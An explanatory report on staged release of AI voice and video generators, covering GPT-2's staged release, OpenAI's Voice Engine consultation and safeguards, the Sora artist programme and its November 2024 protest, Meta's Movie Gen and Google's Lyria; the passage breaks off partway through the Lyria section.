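# Staged release of AI voice and video generators: partner consultation, red-teaming and withheld capabilities

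## Stages of release for models that generate voice and video

Staged deployment means releasing an AI model in steps, to more people or with more features each time, with a review between steps. It became a recognised method in 2019, when OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. Developers have since applied it to models that imitate a particular person's voice or produce realistic video, where it raises questions that did not arise with text.

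### What the models take in and produce

A voice generator turns written text into speech. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) describes three components. Text analysis determines how to pronounce the words. An acoustic model predicts rhythm, intonation and stress, along with timbre, the quality that distinguishes one person's voice from another's. A vocoder then turns those features into an audio waveform.

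Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate new speech that sounds like them. One method is to train an existing model further on the person's recordings, which can take as little as a few seconds of audio. Zero-shot cloning needs no further training. A module called a speaker encoder extracts the characteristics of the voice from a short clip, and the model can then speak any text in that voice. This can be done without the speaker's participation or knowledge.

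*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes three methods of generating video. Text-to-video starts from a written description. Image-to-video animates a still picture, which may be a photograph of a real person. Outpainting extends existing footage beyond the edges of its frame.

Voice clones can fool many people, though not everyone all the time. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 speakers with a commercial service from ElevenLabs, using two recordings of each. Listeners who heard a clone next to the real speaker took them for the same person about 80% of the time. A separate group, asked whether a voice was real, correctly labelled 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. None of these listeners knew the speakers. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet)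 hyperrealistic* (2025) cautions that a partner or close friend may be harder to deceive.

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, ran a similar test with silent five-second clips of one person speaking, made with seven recent video generators. Viewers spotted 52.6% of the fakes, which the paper calls near chance. That slightly understates their performance, because they also recognised 76.0% of the real clips. Their average over both kinds was about 64%, so they were not just guessing. Detection software gave little help, as the best of nine detectors scored 69.7 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Sarfraz and colleagues found that their 87 participants recognised 79% of image-to-video clips but only 43% of text-to-video clips, although each figure is based on six clips.

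### Why a person's likeness changes the question

When OpenAI held back GPT-2, it worried mostly that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and abusive posts cheaply and in large volumes. It also listed impersonation, but voice and video can imitate a person much more closely than text can. They reproduce a likeness, meaning a real person's recognisable face, body or voice, so the harm falls on someone identifiable. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a call in President Biden's cloned voice telling them not to vote in the primary. According to Barrington and colleagues, the man who made the audio earned $150 for it and used a service that cost as little as $5 a month.

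Some of the harm does not depend on deception. Non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual images or video of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent) harms the person depicted even when every viewer knows it is synthetic, so better detection and a more sceptical public do little to reduce this harm.

The other difficulty is that the same audio file may be harmless or harmful depending on its context. A cloned voice reading a bedtime story, for example, may be a gift to a family or the start of a fraud. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) mentions translation and audio editing among the good uses of voice cloning, and scams, propaganda and market manipulation among the bad. A developer sees the request and the output, but rarely how the file is used afterwards. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) similarly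 notes that a filter may be unable to tell consensual from non-consensual sexual content. A developer therefore has to decide what the model may generate, who may use a likeness, and what proof they must provide.

### From prototype to general release

Developers usually start with an internal prototype, then brief officials, journalists or civil-society groups, as OpenAI did with Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model. The next step is a trusted-partner preview, in which a few organisations chosen by the developer get access under contract before any public release. Red-teaming, in which testers make organised attempts to get harmful or forbidden output so that the developer can fix the weaknesses, can take place before, during or after the preview. No standards body prescribes this order, and developers skip or merge steps.

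Developers base safeguards partly on what the testers find. A common safeguard is a classifier, a model that labels prompts or outputs as allowed or disallowed so that the developer can block the disallowed ones. A stricter setting tends to raise both recall, the share of harmful items the safeguard catches, and over-refusal, the blocking of harmless requests. Someone therefore has to decide how many legitimate users to turn away to stop one more abuser.

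Developers may also add provenance signals, which are marks or records showing that a file is AI-generated and which system generated it. A watermark is embedded in the sound or picture itself. C2PA metadata is a signed record of how the file was made, attached to it in an industry-standard format.

A limited launch follows, and then general release. With the general release, the developer usually publishes a system card, which describes the model's risks, tests and safeguards. Even then, the developer may withhold a capability from some or all users. It can later add that capability, narrow access again or withdraw the product.

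Solaiman finds no standard interval between release stages, but estimates that substantial research into a system's social effects takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. A pause of a few days may be long enough to repair a filter, but developers are unlikely to learn in that time how people will use the product.

### The choices between releasing and withholding

Ovadya and Whittlestone break the decision into what to release, when and to whom, rather than arguing over "release" or "don't release". A developer can publish a working system, the source code, the training data, the trained model, or only a paper with more or less detail. It can publish at once, on a fixed date, after a periodic risk review, or after an outside event, such as another group's replication. It can open the system to the public, approve applicants one by one, or grant access to organisations that have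 passed an audit. For systems that allow impersonation, they add the consent of the person imitated, watermarks, a central record of alterations, and a commitment not to thwart detection. They consider none of these sufficient alone.

Their case for caution rests on what they call the access ratchet. A capability becomes dangerous gradually, as malicious users learn of it, obtain a tool they can operate, and find it worth using. Wider access is very hard to reverse. Fairly high-quality synthetic faces had existed for over a year, but people with no technical skill could use them for fake accounts only once websites let anyone produce one instantly.

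Delay at an early stage can therefore give people more time to prepare. They concede, though, that a "defector" may publish the same thing, and that separate pieces of harmless research can combine into a harmful tool. I think the value of a delay depends less on its length than on whether anyone builds defences in the meantime.

Solaiman arranges the options by how much outsiders receive, from nothing to everything.

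| Level of access | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or selected samples | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Successive releases over a period of time | GPT-2 in 2019 |
| Hosted | Use through an interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Queries from their own software, which the developer can track and limit | GPT-3 at its launch |
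| Downloadable | The model itself, but not every component behind it | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | The model, training data, code and documentation | BLOOM |

Towards the open end of the scale, outside researchers can examine a system more thoroughly and power is less concentrated in a few companies, but the developer loses control over how the system is used. The staged level fits awkwardly among the other five because it describes how release proceeds over time, rather than how open the system is at a given point. A staged release can pass through several of the other levels or stop at one.

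The sharpest change between release stages comes with open weights, which are model parameters published for anyone to download and run or change outside the developer's control. A company can close a user's account on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file once someone has downloaded it. Stability AI faced this problem when the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

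*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that even after a model is published, running it may take hardware few people can afford, while a simple interface can let people with no technical skill use a model. The paper cites applications built on image generators that people have used to make non-consensual intimate imagery, including of minors. An easy-to-use app for an existing model can therefore change the risk as much as a new model does.

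### GPT-2, the first test case

GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text and can continue a prompt for a page or more. In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training), and withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) called the decision an experiment and said the company was not sure it was right. The announcement promised further discussion in six months but gave no schedule of releases. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, when it published a version with 355 million parameters. A version with 774 million followed in August and the full model in November.

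Between release steps, four research groups studied the larger versions. Cornell University tested whether readers believed the text, the Middlebury Institute examined use by extremists, the University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) includes the terms of the sharing agreement. Partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and gave it their manuscripts 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block publication, but only on safety grounds.

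In the Cornell study, readers gave the three larger versions credibility scores of 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, from smallest to largest. OpenAI took the small last increase as a reason to publish the full model. This reasoning is sensible for a single step, but a developer who repeated it over many versions could approve a large total increase without any one step looking serious.

Other findings weighed against release. The Middlebury group showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had written in August that a deployed detector would probably need 99.9% or better. It had also said that partners' findings might change its plans, without saying which findings would. OpenAI went ahead with the release. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", based largely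 on watching public forums, and acknowledged that states and skilled criminal groups would be hard to observe. Solaiman and colleagues judged that staging mainly affected attackers with low or moderate skill. This record does not show whether staging limited misuse or GPT-2 was simply not very useful to criminals.

Critics objected to the process as much as to the result. In February 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that a few journalists had tried the full model while academics could not, and that OpenAI had published a list of risks instead of a rigorous assessment. It also rejected the company's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw quiet until the vendor repairs it. Fake text has no vendor to repair it by a given date. EFF wanted a wider group of researchers and policy experts to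 give their views before such decisions. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, was among those who called the episode a publicity stunt.

Opinion on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 divided partly by profession. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recalled that many machine-learning researchers were critical, while policy specialists were largely positive. The strongest evidence against OpenAI's position was that others could replicate the model. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. One independent researcher dropped his plan to publish a copy after talking to OpenAI and others, but Vanya Cohen, then a recent Brown University graduate, helped publish one. Cohen argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing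 AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy, but that it might be valuable as a precedent.

The staged release of GPT-2 is a limited precedent for voice and video, and Solaiman and colleagues expected images, video and audio to bring new challenges. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size, and it could not take back a version once people had downloaded it. A company that runs a voice or video generator on its own servers can instead stage the release by user and by feature. For example, it can let people animate landscapes before faces, then disable face animation if the trial goes badly.

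## Consulting governments, media and civil society: OpenAI's Voice Engine

Voice Engine is OpenAI's voice-cloning model. It uses text and a 15-second recording of a person to produce speech that closely resembles that person's voice. OpenAI built it in late 2022 and released it feature by feature. From autumn 2023 the public could hear a few fixed voices, while only a small group of organisations could clone new ones. OpenAI planned to enlarge that group in March 2024 but decided against it, a decision a spokesperson attributed to outside advice. The case is therefore useful for studying what consultation can change, although most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

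### How the model works

OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts, according to its *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). The model learned to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text, allowing for differences in voice, accent and speaking style. It generates speech by diffusion, starting with random noise and removing it step by step until the result closely matches how the person in the sample would say the words. This is zero-shot cloning, meaning that OpenAI does not fine-tune the model for each speaker. The sample needs to be only fifteen seconds long, and many people have posted more speech than that online.

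Jeff Harris, a member of OpenAI's product staff, told TechCrunch that the company discards the voice sample after each request. Users had no controls for pitch, tone or cadence, but the clone kept the mood of the sample, so an excited recording produced excited speech. Harris would say only that the training data was a mix of licensed and publicly available material.

The Dutch technology site Tweakers pointed out in *OpenAI toont text-to-speech-AI die stem kan nabootsen na 15 seconden audio* that OpenAI's March 2024 announcement came without a white paper or other technical description. OpenAI published its explanation ten weeks later but included no test results, so outsiders still could not tell how often the clones fooled listeners or how well the safeguards worked.

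### Fixed voices first

OpenAI first tested a prototype internally on what it called a mix of public and private voice samples. It said it did not use the results to train the models behind its products, but it did not say whether the people in the samples had agreed to the tests. Starting in summer 2023, it showed the prototype to "global policymakers at the highest levels" and discussed the risks with them.

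By then OpenAI was already preparing a product. In May 2023 it had begun choosing voices with help from professional actors, talent agencies, casting directors and industry advisers, and that September it added five spoken voices to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) explains that the technology was limited to voice chat because criminals could use it to impersonate public figures or commit fraud. In November OpenAI added six preset voices to its API for developers to use in their own software. Actors had recorded a 15-second sample for each voice.

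When a model offers only preset voices, the developer decides whom it imitates. A fraudster can still have an actor's voice read a dishonest script, but cannot make it sound like the victim's daughter. This prevents the most personal kind of harm without the developer having to judge each request.

Spotify was an early exception. In its September 2023 announcement, OpenAI mentioned that Spotify was using the same technology to translate podcasts into other languages in the podcasters' own voices. The podcasters presumably took part willingly, but a large company was publishing cloned speech about six months before OpenAI publicly previewed custom voices. In its June 2024 history of the model, OpenAI did not mention Spotify and wrote that it had launched the September capability only for ChatGPT's voice feature.

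### From a hundred developers to ten

OpenAI started testing custom voices privately with a few partners in late 2023, and by early March 2024 it was close to selling them. *OpenAI Voice Cloning Tool*, All Global News' rewrite of a TechCrunch report, describes a draft announcement that TechCrunch later saw. The draft gave a launch date of 7 March and the name Custom Voices. OpenAI planned to give about 100 "trusted developers" access before a broader launch, with priority for applications that had a social benefit or used the technology in innovative and responsible ways. It had also set prices, starting at $15 per million characters, which TechCrunch calculated was less than a dollar for an hour of speech.

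OpenAI postponed the launch of Voice Engine at the last moment. The Japan Times reported that, at a press briefing earlier in March, the company had described a plan to give up to 100 developers access. When it presented the tool on 29 March, developers could not apply, and only about ten had access. A spokesperson said OpenAI had scaled back the plan after feedback from policymakers, industry experts, educators and creatives.

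Edwards (2024) gave a slightly different explanation in *OpenAI Can Re-Create Human Voices—but Won’t Release the Tech Yet*, writing that the company had thought further about the ethical implications. The two accounts are compatible, but the spokesperson gave outsiders more of the credit. Neither identifies an objection that changed the plan.

The usual description of the episode as a cut from 100 developers to ten can also mislead, because nobody lost access. The ten had been working with OpenAI since late 2023, and OpenAI cancelled an expansion before any new customer had built a product on the model. This is good evidence that consultation can stop a launch while stopping is still easy, but not that the same advice would have led OpenAI to withdraw a product with paying customers.

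OpenAI had not given up its commercial plans for Voice Engine. It applied to register the name as a trademark on 19 March, twelve days after the abandoned launch date, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone’s voice* (2024). OpenAI said that the risks of cloned speech were "especially top of mind in an election year". The fake Biden call in New Hampshire had taken place two months earlier, and several start-ups were already selling voice cloning.

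### Five uses and the partners' terms

OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) describes what five of the partners did with the model.

| Partner | Use of Voice Engine |
|---|---|
| Age of Learning, an education company | Voice-overs for scripted lessons and, together with GPT-4, spoken replies to individual pupils |
| HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses | Translation of videos in the speaker's own voice, with the speaker's native accent kept |
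| Dimagi, which builds tools for community health workers | Spoken feedback for the workers in languages such as Swahili and Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya |
| Livox, a communication app for people with disabilities | A choice of natural voices for people who cannot speak, consistent across languages |
| The Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute at Lifespan, a US health system | A trial for patients whose speech cancer or neurological disease had damaged |

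Harris told TechCrunch that OpenAI was giving priority to uses that were "low risk" and "socially beneficial". That is a sensible way to begin, and tests with partners chosen this way can show whether the voices are good and whether people find them useful. But they reveal very little about how often the public would misuse the model. A hospital has signed a contract and has patients and a reputation to protect, constraints that don't apply to an anonymous customer with a stolen credit card.

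The hospital trial also exposed a difficulty with consent. Doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, using the soundtrack of a video she had made for a school project. OpenAI's terms required her consent, but a service that asks speakers to prove consent by reading a text aloud may exclude patients like her. People who have never been able to speak face a related problem, because their synthetic voice has to be based on someone else's. OpenAI did not say who had supplied the voices for Livox.

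The partners agreed to OpenAI's usage policies, which barred them from impersonating a person or organisation without consent or a legal right. They also had to obtain the original speaker's explicit and informed consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They could not build tools that let individual users create their own voices. This last rule was probably the most important, because without it a single partner could have used its private access to offer voice cloning to the public.

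TechCrunch also reported a ban on the voices of minors, political figures and people who had died. OpenAI did not give the age of the patient with the school video, so it is unclear whether the ban on minors' voices had a medical exception.

OpenAI added two safeguards of its own, a watermark and what it called proactive monitoring. Harris said the watermark was inaudible and "tamper resistant", and that it let the company trace a clip to the developer who generated it. OpenAI kept the detection tool private because publishing it might help people defeat the watermark, but this means a journalist or bank with a suspicious recording would have to ask OpenAI to check it.

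The monitoring is harder to assess because OpenAI did not explain what it watched for or whether it had found any breaches. A year later, All Global News noted that the company still had not detailed how it would enforce its rules. Staff can call ten known partners to check on them but could not do so with thousands of customers, which is why OpenAI wanted further checks before any wide release.

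### The two conditions for wide release

In the March 2024 announcement, OpenAI said that any broad deployment of synthetic voices should come with a voice authentication step to verify that the original speaker was knowingly adding their voice. It also called for a "no-go voice list" that would detect and block new voices that sounded too much like prominent figures.

OpenAI has since put a version of its first proposal into practice. At the time of the announcement, it was testing a check in which speakers read out randomly generated text. Its current developer guide requires a recording of the speaker reading a set consent statement, along with a sample in the same voice. Rivals have adopted similar checks. The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature* describes a spoken passphrase followed by a comparison of the two recordings. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design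 voices from prompts and clone them* that Google also asks for consent before its software clones a voice. These companies had their own reasons to prevent fraud, so the similarity does not prove that OpenAI's proposal influenced them.

It is less clear what happened to the no-go list. OpenAI forbids impersonation in the guide, and tells customers who design a voice from a written description not to request the voice of a named person or public figure. It does not describe a list of protected voices or a system that detects them. OpenAI may use one without saying so, since details could help people get around it.

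Such a list would have limits even if it worked well. Someone has to decide who counts as prominent, and a customer who happens to sound like a famous actor might be unable to use their own voice. The list would also not protect a private individual whose voice a fraudster uses to call a grandparent; only the consent check does that. The list is more useful against political deception, where the targets are few and well known.

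OpenAI said it believed a broad deployment should come with both protections. It did not define "broad", set a required accuracy or commit to an outside test. Today it offers voice cloning only to customers it considers eligible, and could argue that this is not yet a broad deployment. Without a definition, outsiders cannot tell when the protections would apply.

### The four steps for everyone else

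In the announcement, OpenAI also urged banks to phase out the use of customers' voices as a security check and policymakers to explore ways to protect people's voices. It said the public should learn what AI can do, including that it can be used to deceive, and called on the industry to speed up work on methods for tracing where sound and video come from.

The advice to banks was well founded. TechCrunch noted that Joseph Cox, a reporter at Vice, had already fooled a bank's authentication system with a cloned voice. But OpenAI cannot change a bank's security procedures, and its June 2024 update repeated the advice without naming any bank or regulator that had acted on it.

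OpenAI did not endorse a particular law. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls, had already moved to make AI-voiced campaigns like the New Hampshire one illegal. TechCrunch attributed this to the fake Biden call, so the move does not show that OpenAI's demonstrations to policymakers had worked, although the demonstrations may have helped some officials understand the problem sooner.

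OpenAI could do more itself about the other two steps, public education and tracing. It published samples of cloned speech, which helped teach the public what the technology could do, but it did not report how many people learned from them. It also watermarked Voice Engine's output, and in its current guide it tells customers who design voices from a description to preserve watermarks and other marks of origin. OpenAI kept the detector private, which made the watermark less useful to anyone else.

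In its June 2024 update, OpenAI presented these four steps as goals that the partner preview was meant to support. The work of ten developers on lessons, translations and speech aids seems unlikely to persuade a bank to change its security, but the publicity around the preview might. OpenAI was in effect using its decision not to release a product as a public warning, which helps only if the people warned use the extra time to prepare.

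### The preview after 2024

In March 2025, four months after the US election, TechCrunch's *A year later, OpenAI still hasn't released its voice cloning tool* reported that Voice Engine remained in limited preview. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was still learning from its partners, who were now using the tool for customer support and video game characters as well as speech therapy. Two months later, BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) reported no change and welcomed the delay. Concern about the 2024 election may explain why OpenAI held back at first, but it cannot explain why the preview continued.

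The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new AI voice models with customizable speaking styles* reported that OpenAI's new voice model, gpt-4o-mini-tts, at first offered only preset voices, with custom ones planned for later. The article added that Voice Engine "appears to have been replaced" by the broader abilities of GPT-4o, OpenAI's model for text, images and sound.

By December 2025, OpenAI was widening access to a service called Custom Voices. Salama (2025) told developers in *Updates for developers building with voice* that it was open to eligible customers, who had to apply through OpenAI's sales staff. In September 2026, OpenAI extended custom voices to GPT-Live-1, a model that can listen and speak at the same time (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*).

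OpenAI had chosen the name Custom Voices for Voice Engine before it cancelled the launch, but the service that now has that name may not use the same model. Salama tied the service to newer audio models, and neither his post nor the current developer guide mentions Voice Engine. The capability OpenAI withheld in 2024 has reached more customers, apparently through different technology. Neither document explains what OpenAI learned from the preview or why it now considers wider access acceptable.

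On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down two older speech models with preset voices, tts-1 and tts-1-hd, on 6 January 2027. These are probably the Voice Engine models that developers have used since November 2023, although OpenAI does not identify them as such.

Snell (2026), in *OpenAI silences familiar voices*, described how the change affected customers. Snell, who publishes an audio newsletter, learned of it by email and spent a week looking for a replacement. He also wrote about Listen Later, a service that reads saved articles aloud and has many visually impaired users. Some of its customers had listened to the same voice for years and grown attached to it. The debate in 2024 was mostly about people whose voices a model might copy. Snell's account shows that listeners can also come to depend on a synthetic voice, and that withdrawing it can harm them.

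### What the consultation achieved

In both of its 2024 posts about Voice Engine, OpenAI said it was engaging with US and international partners from government, media, entertainment, education, civil society "and beyond". It did not name any ministry, newspaper, union or charity among them. It also did not publish the questions it asked, the answers it received or the suggestions it turned down, so readers cannot check what the partners contributed. For GPT-2, by contrast, OpenAI had named the four university groups that studied the model and published much of what they found.

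Consultation before a release can serve at least four purposes. A developer may want to warn people about what is coming, gather information it lacks, or get the consent of those the product will affect. It may also want legitimacy, meaning outsiders accept the decision as fairly made even if they would have chosen differently. A single meeting can serve several of these purposes, but showing that it served each one takes different evidence.

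The evidence is strongest that consultation served to warn officials and the public. OpenAI demonstrated the model to policymakers months before custom voices were available to developers, then publicly described a product it was not selling. However, warning people requires little of a developer, because an official can watch a demonstration and leave alarmed without having influenced the product.

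Some evidence suggests that OpenAI also gathered information and used it. If the spokesperson's account is right, OpenAI changed a launch plan that already had a date and a price list because of feedback it received in early 2024. OpenAI has not made that feedback public.

Carlos Pereira, the chief executive of Livox, one of the partners, told TechCrunch that the technology was "really impressive" and the best of its kind he had seen. According to All Global News, Livox still could not build it into a product, because it needed an internet connection and many Livox customers do not have a reliable one. Pereira hoped for an offline version, which would help those customers, but OpenAI would lose much of its ability to monitor use or cut off an abuser. A preview should bring this sort of conflict to light. Pereira also said that OpenAI had told him nothing about a possible public launch.

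OpenAI also wanted legitimacy. Harris said the company wanted "everyone" to feel good about how it deployed the technology. The cancelled expansion counts in its favour, since a company that only wanted to appear to listen would be unlikely to give up customers. All Global News mentions a more sceptical reading, that OpenAI may have hoped to avoid regulatory investigations. Publishing the list of advisers would have helped to settle the matter by showing whether OpenAI had heard from fraud investigators and voice actors, or mainly from organisations that already wanted the product.

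The evidence is weakest for consent, except in the narrow sense that partners needed permission from each person whose voice they cloned. OpenAI kept the final decision, and there is no sign that any group it consulted could block a release. Voice actors had the most obvious reason to want that power. TechCrunch cited pay of $12 to $79 an hour for their work, while an hour of Voice Engine's speech cost less than a dollar.

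Replica Studios, a voice-cloning start-up, had signed an agreement with the US actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and ElevenLabs paid people when customers used their cloned voices. OpenAI planned no such arrangements in the near term. Harris said the company was watching the effect on voice actors closely, and that he expected the technology to give them plenty of opportunity to extend their reach. The actors who recorded OpenAI's preset voices had agreed to the use of their own likeness, but they could not agree on behalf of colleagues who might lose work because of it.

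## Early access for artists, studios and rights holders

Developers of video and music generators often let artists use a model months before the public can. The artists show what the tool is good for, and their work helps advertise it. They also have interests to protect, since a model may copy their style or likeness, or take their work. The best-documented case is OpenAI's 2024 programme for the first version of Sora, its video generator, partly because some of the artists rebelled.

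### How OpenAI chose the artists

OpenAI showed Sora to the public in February 2024 and gave early access to visual artists, designers and filmmakers. OpenAI's March blog post, *Sora* (2024), presented work by seven artists and studios. They included shy kids, a Toronto company that made a short film about a balloon man, and the sculptor Alexander Reben, who was already OpenAI's artist in residence. The artists edited their own videos and could alter what Sora had generated. Every comment OpenAI published from them was favourable. The director Paul Trillo said he no longer felt restricted by "time, money, other people's permission".

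OpenAI did not explain in the post how it had picked them. According to a press report relayed by OODA Loop, the company would not say how many people were testing Sora or what rules it had set for the films it showcased.

OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), released with the launch in December, reported that more than 300 users in over 60 countries had made over 500,000 requests in nine months. That is roughly six requests per person per day, which means many of the artists must have used the model seriously. OpenAI still gave no selection criteria or breakdown by profession. Three hundred directors who wanted to try the tool would probably give different advice from a group that included animators worried about their jobs.

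The artists' role is also unclear. In the system card, OpenAI described their task as advising on how to make the model most helpful to creative professionals, and it treated red-teaming as a separate exercise. But the artists who later protested wrote that OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers and creative partners". Red-teamers try to make a product fail, which conflicts with a creative partner's aim of making it look good. In the system card, OpenAI thanked 20 individual red-teamers by name but the artists only as a group.

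### What the artists' feedback changed

OpenAI linked several decisions about Sora to the programme.

| What OpenAI learned | What it decided | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A visible watermark got in the way of artists' work | Paying users could download videos without it, though the files kept their C2PA metadata | Looser |
| Storytelling sometimes calls for sensitive material | Sora would allow more than ChatGPT in some sensitive areas | Looser |
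| Some uses carried a risk of harm | Stricter limits in the product, in areas OpenAI did not list | Stricter |
| Artists valued being able to animate photos and videos of real people | Only a subset of users could upload them at first, under close monitoring | Restricted despite demand |

The watermark decision is the clearest example of feedback changing a product, because OpenAI described both the complaint and its response. It also shows the limits of asking only artists. A watermark inconveniences the person making a video but benefits the people who watch it, and OpenAI did not report asking any viewers. Paying for a subscription doesn't show that a customer is honest, and although the metadata remained, viewers need software to read it.

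OpenAI allowed more sensitive material because it expected filmmakers and studios to use Sora in their work. This is reasonable, since a war film may need violence that would be out of place in a general chatbot. OpenAI had learned from an invited group what professionals needed, but it then sold the product to adults in general and did not describe any check that a customer was an artist. It also did not name the sensitive areas.

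OpenAI limited uploads of images of people because of the potential for abuse, even though artists in the programme had told it that the feature was a powerful creative tool. OpenAI also used prompts from the programme in its internal tests for nudity, violence, self-harm and deceptive election content, which helped it set the thresholds for blocking. The artists' ordinary requests were useful for this because red-teamers' prompts are deliberately extreme.

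OpenAI also designed the system to rewrite prompts that asked for a video in the style of a living artist, which may have helped artists outside the programme. It acknowledged that some creators might be concerned about imitation, but did not attribute this rule to the testers' advice.

### The protest of November 2024

On 26 November 2024, some of the testers put a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, through which anyone could use Sora. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends access to Sora video generation tool after artists protest*, citing the Washington Post, reported that the group numbered around 20. OpenAI ended the public access after three hours by suspending access for every artist in the programme. *Art in the Cage of Digital Reproduction* (Elwes, 2024), an account by one of the organisers, reports that the public had made 217 videos by then.

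The protesters had shared only a connection to OpenAI's servers, and the company could close that connection. Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that leaking the model's code and weights would have been far more damaging.

In *Dear Corporate AI Overlords*, the open letter published with the tool, Elwes, Akten and colleagues objected first to unpaid work. They wrote that hundreds of artists were testing for bugs and giving feedback to a company worth $150 billion. A few would win a competition to have their Sora films screened, for what they called minimal compensation.

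Their second complaint was that OpenAI's staff had to approve every output before an artist could share it. This made the programme seem to them more about publicity than about creative expression and critique. They called this "art washing", meaning that OpenAI was using artists to tell the world that Sora was good for art.

The group did not oppose AI as a tool for art, and it recommended open-source video generators that artists could run and train themselves. It was not asking for a more cautious release. Elwes later described the programme as "prescriptive" and full of legal and creative limitations. On this point the protesters, like the artists whose feedback OpenAI had acted on, wanted fewer restrictions.

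OpenAI replied that participation was voluntary, with no obligation to use the tool or give feedback. It said hundreds of artists had helped it prioritise features and safeguards, and it promised further support through grants and events. The Decoder (2024) reported that testers only had to use Sora responsibly and not share confidential details. *OpenAI's AI video generator Sora was leaked in 'artist protest'* (Tom's Guide) added that OpenAI had paid for some projects, and mentioned a programme of Sora shorts at the Tribeca Film Festival.

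This answers part of the complaint about pay, because free use of a model unavailable to others had value and artists could decline the offer. But a voluntary deal can still be a poor one, and OpenAI did not publish how much it had paid or to how many artists.

In the statements the press reported, OpenAI did not respond to the complaint about approval. It may have required approval to protect confidentiality, since any clip from an unreleased model reveals what the model can do. The rule would still have let OpenAI choose which results the public saw, including any failures. The protesters gave no example of a clip that OpenAI had refused to approve.

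It is hard to tell how many testers agreed with the protesters. Twenty people would be less than 7% of the programme, and another participant, André Allen Anjos, said the protesters' views did not reflect those of most artists in it. Quartz reported that more than 630 people had signed the letter by the next morning, but anyone was invited to sign, so the number mostly reflects support from outside the programme. The group declined to tell Artnet News whether it feared repercussions. The other testers had agreed to keep details confidential, so their silence is weak evidence that they were content.

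A Tom's Guide writer who found OpenAI's rollout too cautious thought testers should save their criticism until after the launch, when others could try the tool too. Waiting would be fairer to the developer, but artists who wait lose the chance to influence the launch. OpenAI published Sora's system card thirteen days after the protest and did not mention the protest in it.

### Movie Gen and the Blumhouse filmmakers

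Meta let Blumhouse, a production company known for horror films, choose filmmakers to test Movie Gen, Meta's set of models for generating and editing video and sound. According to Meta's *Partnering with Blumhouse, creators, and the entertainment industry* (2024), Blumhouse selected Aneesh Chaganty, Casey Affleck and the Spurlock Sisters. Blumhouse already knew the sisters from its fellowship for filmmakers. Meta also showed work by online creators, including the artist Paige Piskin.

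The directors worked with Meta's researchers and used the generated clips in longer pieces. Meta gave them an open brief, which it described on the project's website as making something they found interesting or useful. Like the Voice Engine preview, this arrangement was better suited to finding uses for the technology than to identifying its dangers.

Meta reported that Movie Gen helped the directors to express ideas faster, explore a film's mood and create sound effects. It called their feedback "actionable" and "concrete" and planned to act on it before any public release, but did not name any specific changes. Jason Blum, the head of Blumhouse, had welcomed the chance for filmmakers to comment on the technology's "pros and cons". Meta's post described the pros at length, but the closest it came to a con was the remark that nothing replaces hands-on filmmaking experience.

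Chaganty's contribution shows how closely testing and publicity can overlap. He took footage he had shot when he was young and used Movie Gen to add aliens or move a scene to Manhattan. His three-minute film, *i h8 ai*, starts from the idea that he should hate a technology that could wreck his industry. Channels TV described it as "packaged like an advert". Chaganty's enthusiasm may well have been sincere, but Meta can use a film like this to answer its critics, and viewers learn little from it about what he would have changed about the tool.

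Meta planned to continue the pilot in 2025 with more creators. It chose not to release Movie Gen at the time, so there was no public product to check for the directors' suggestions.

### Lyria, Dream Track and the use of a singer's voice

In November 2023, nine singers and rappers, among them Charli XCX, John Legend and T-Pain, let Google generate songs in their voices. Google DeepMind's *Transforming the future of music creation* (2023) introduced the model, Lyria, and Dream Track, an experiment that used it on YouTube. A small group of US video creators could type a topic and pick one of the nine artists. Lyria then produced a song of up to 30 seconds, with lyrics, a backing track and a synthetic version of the artist's voice.

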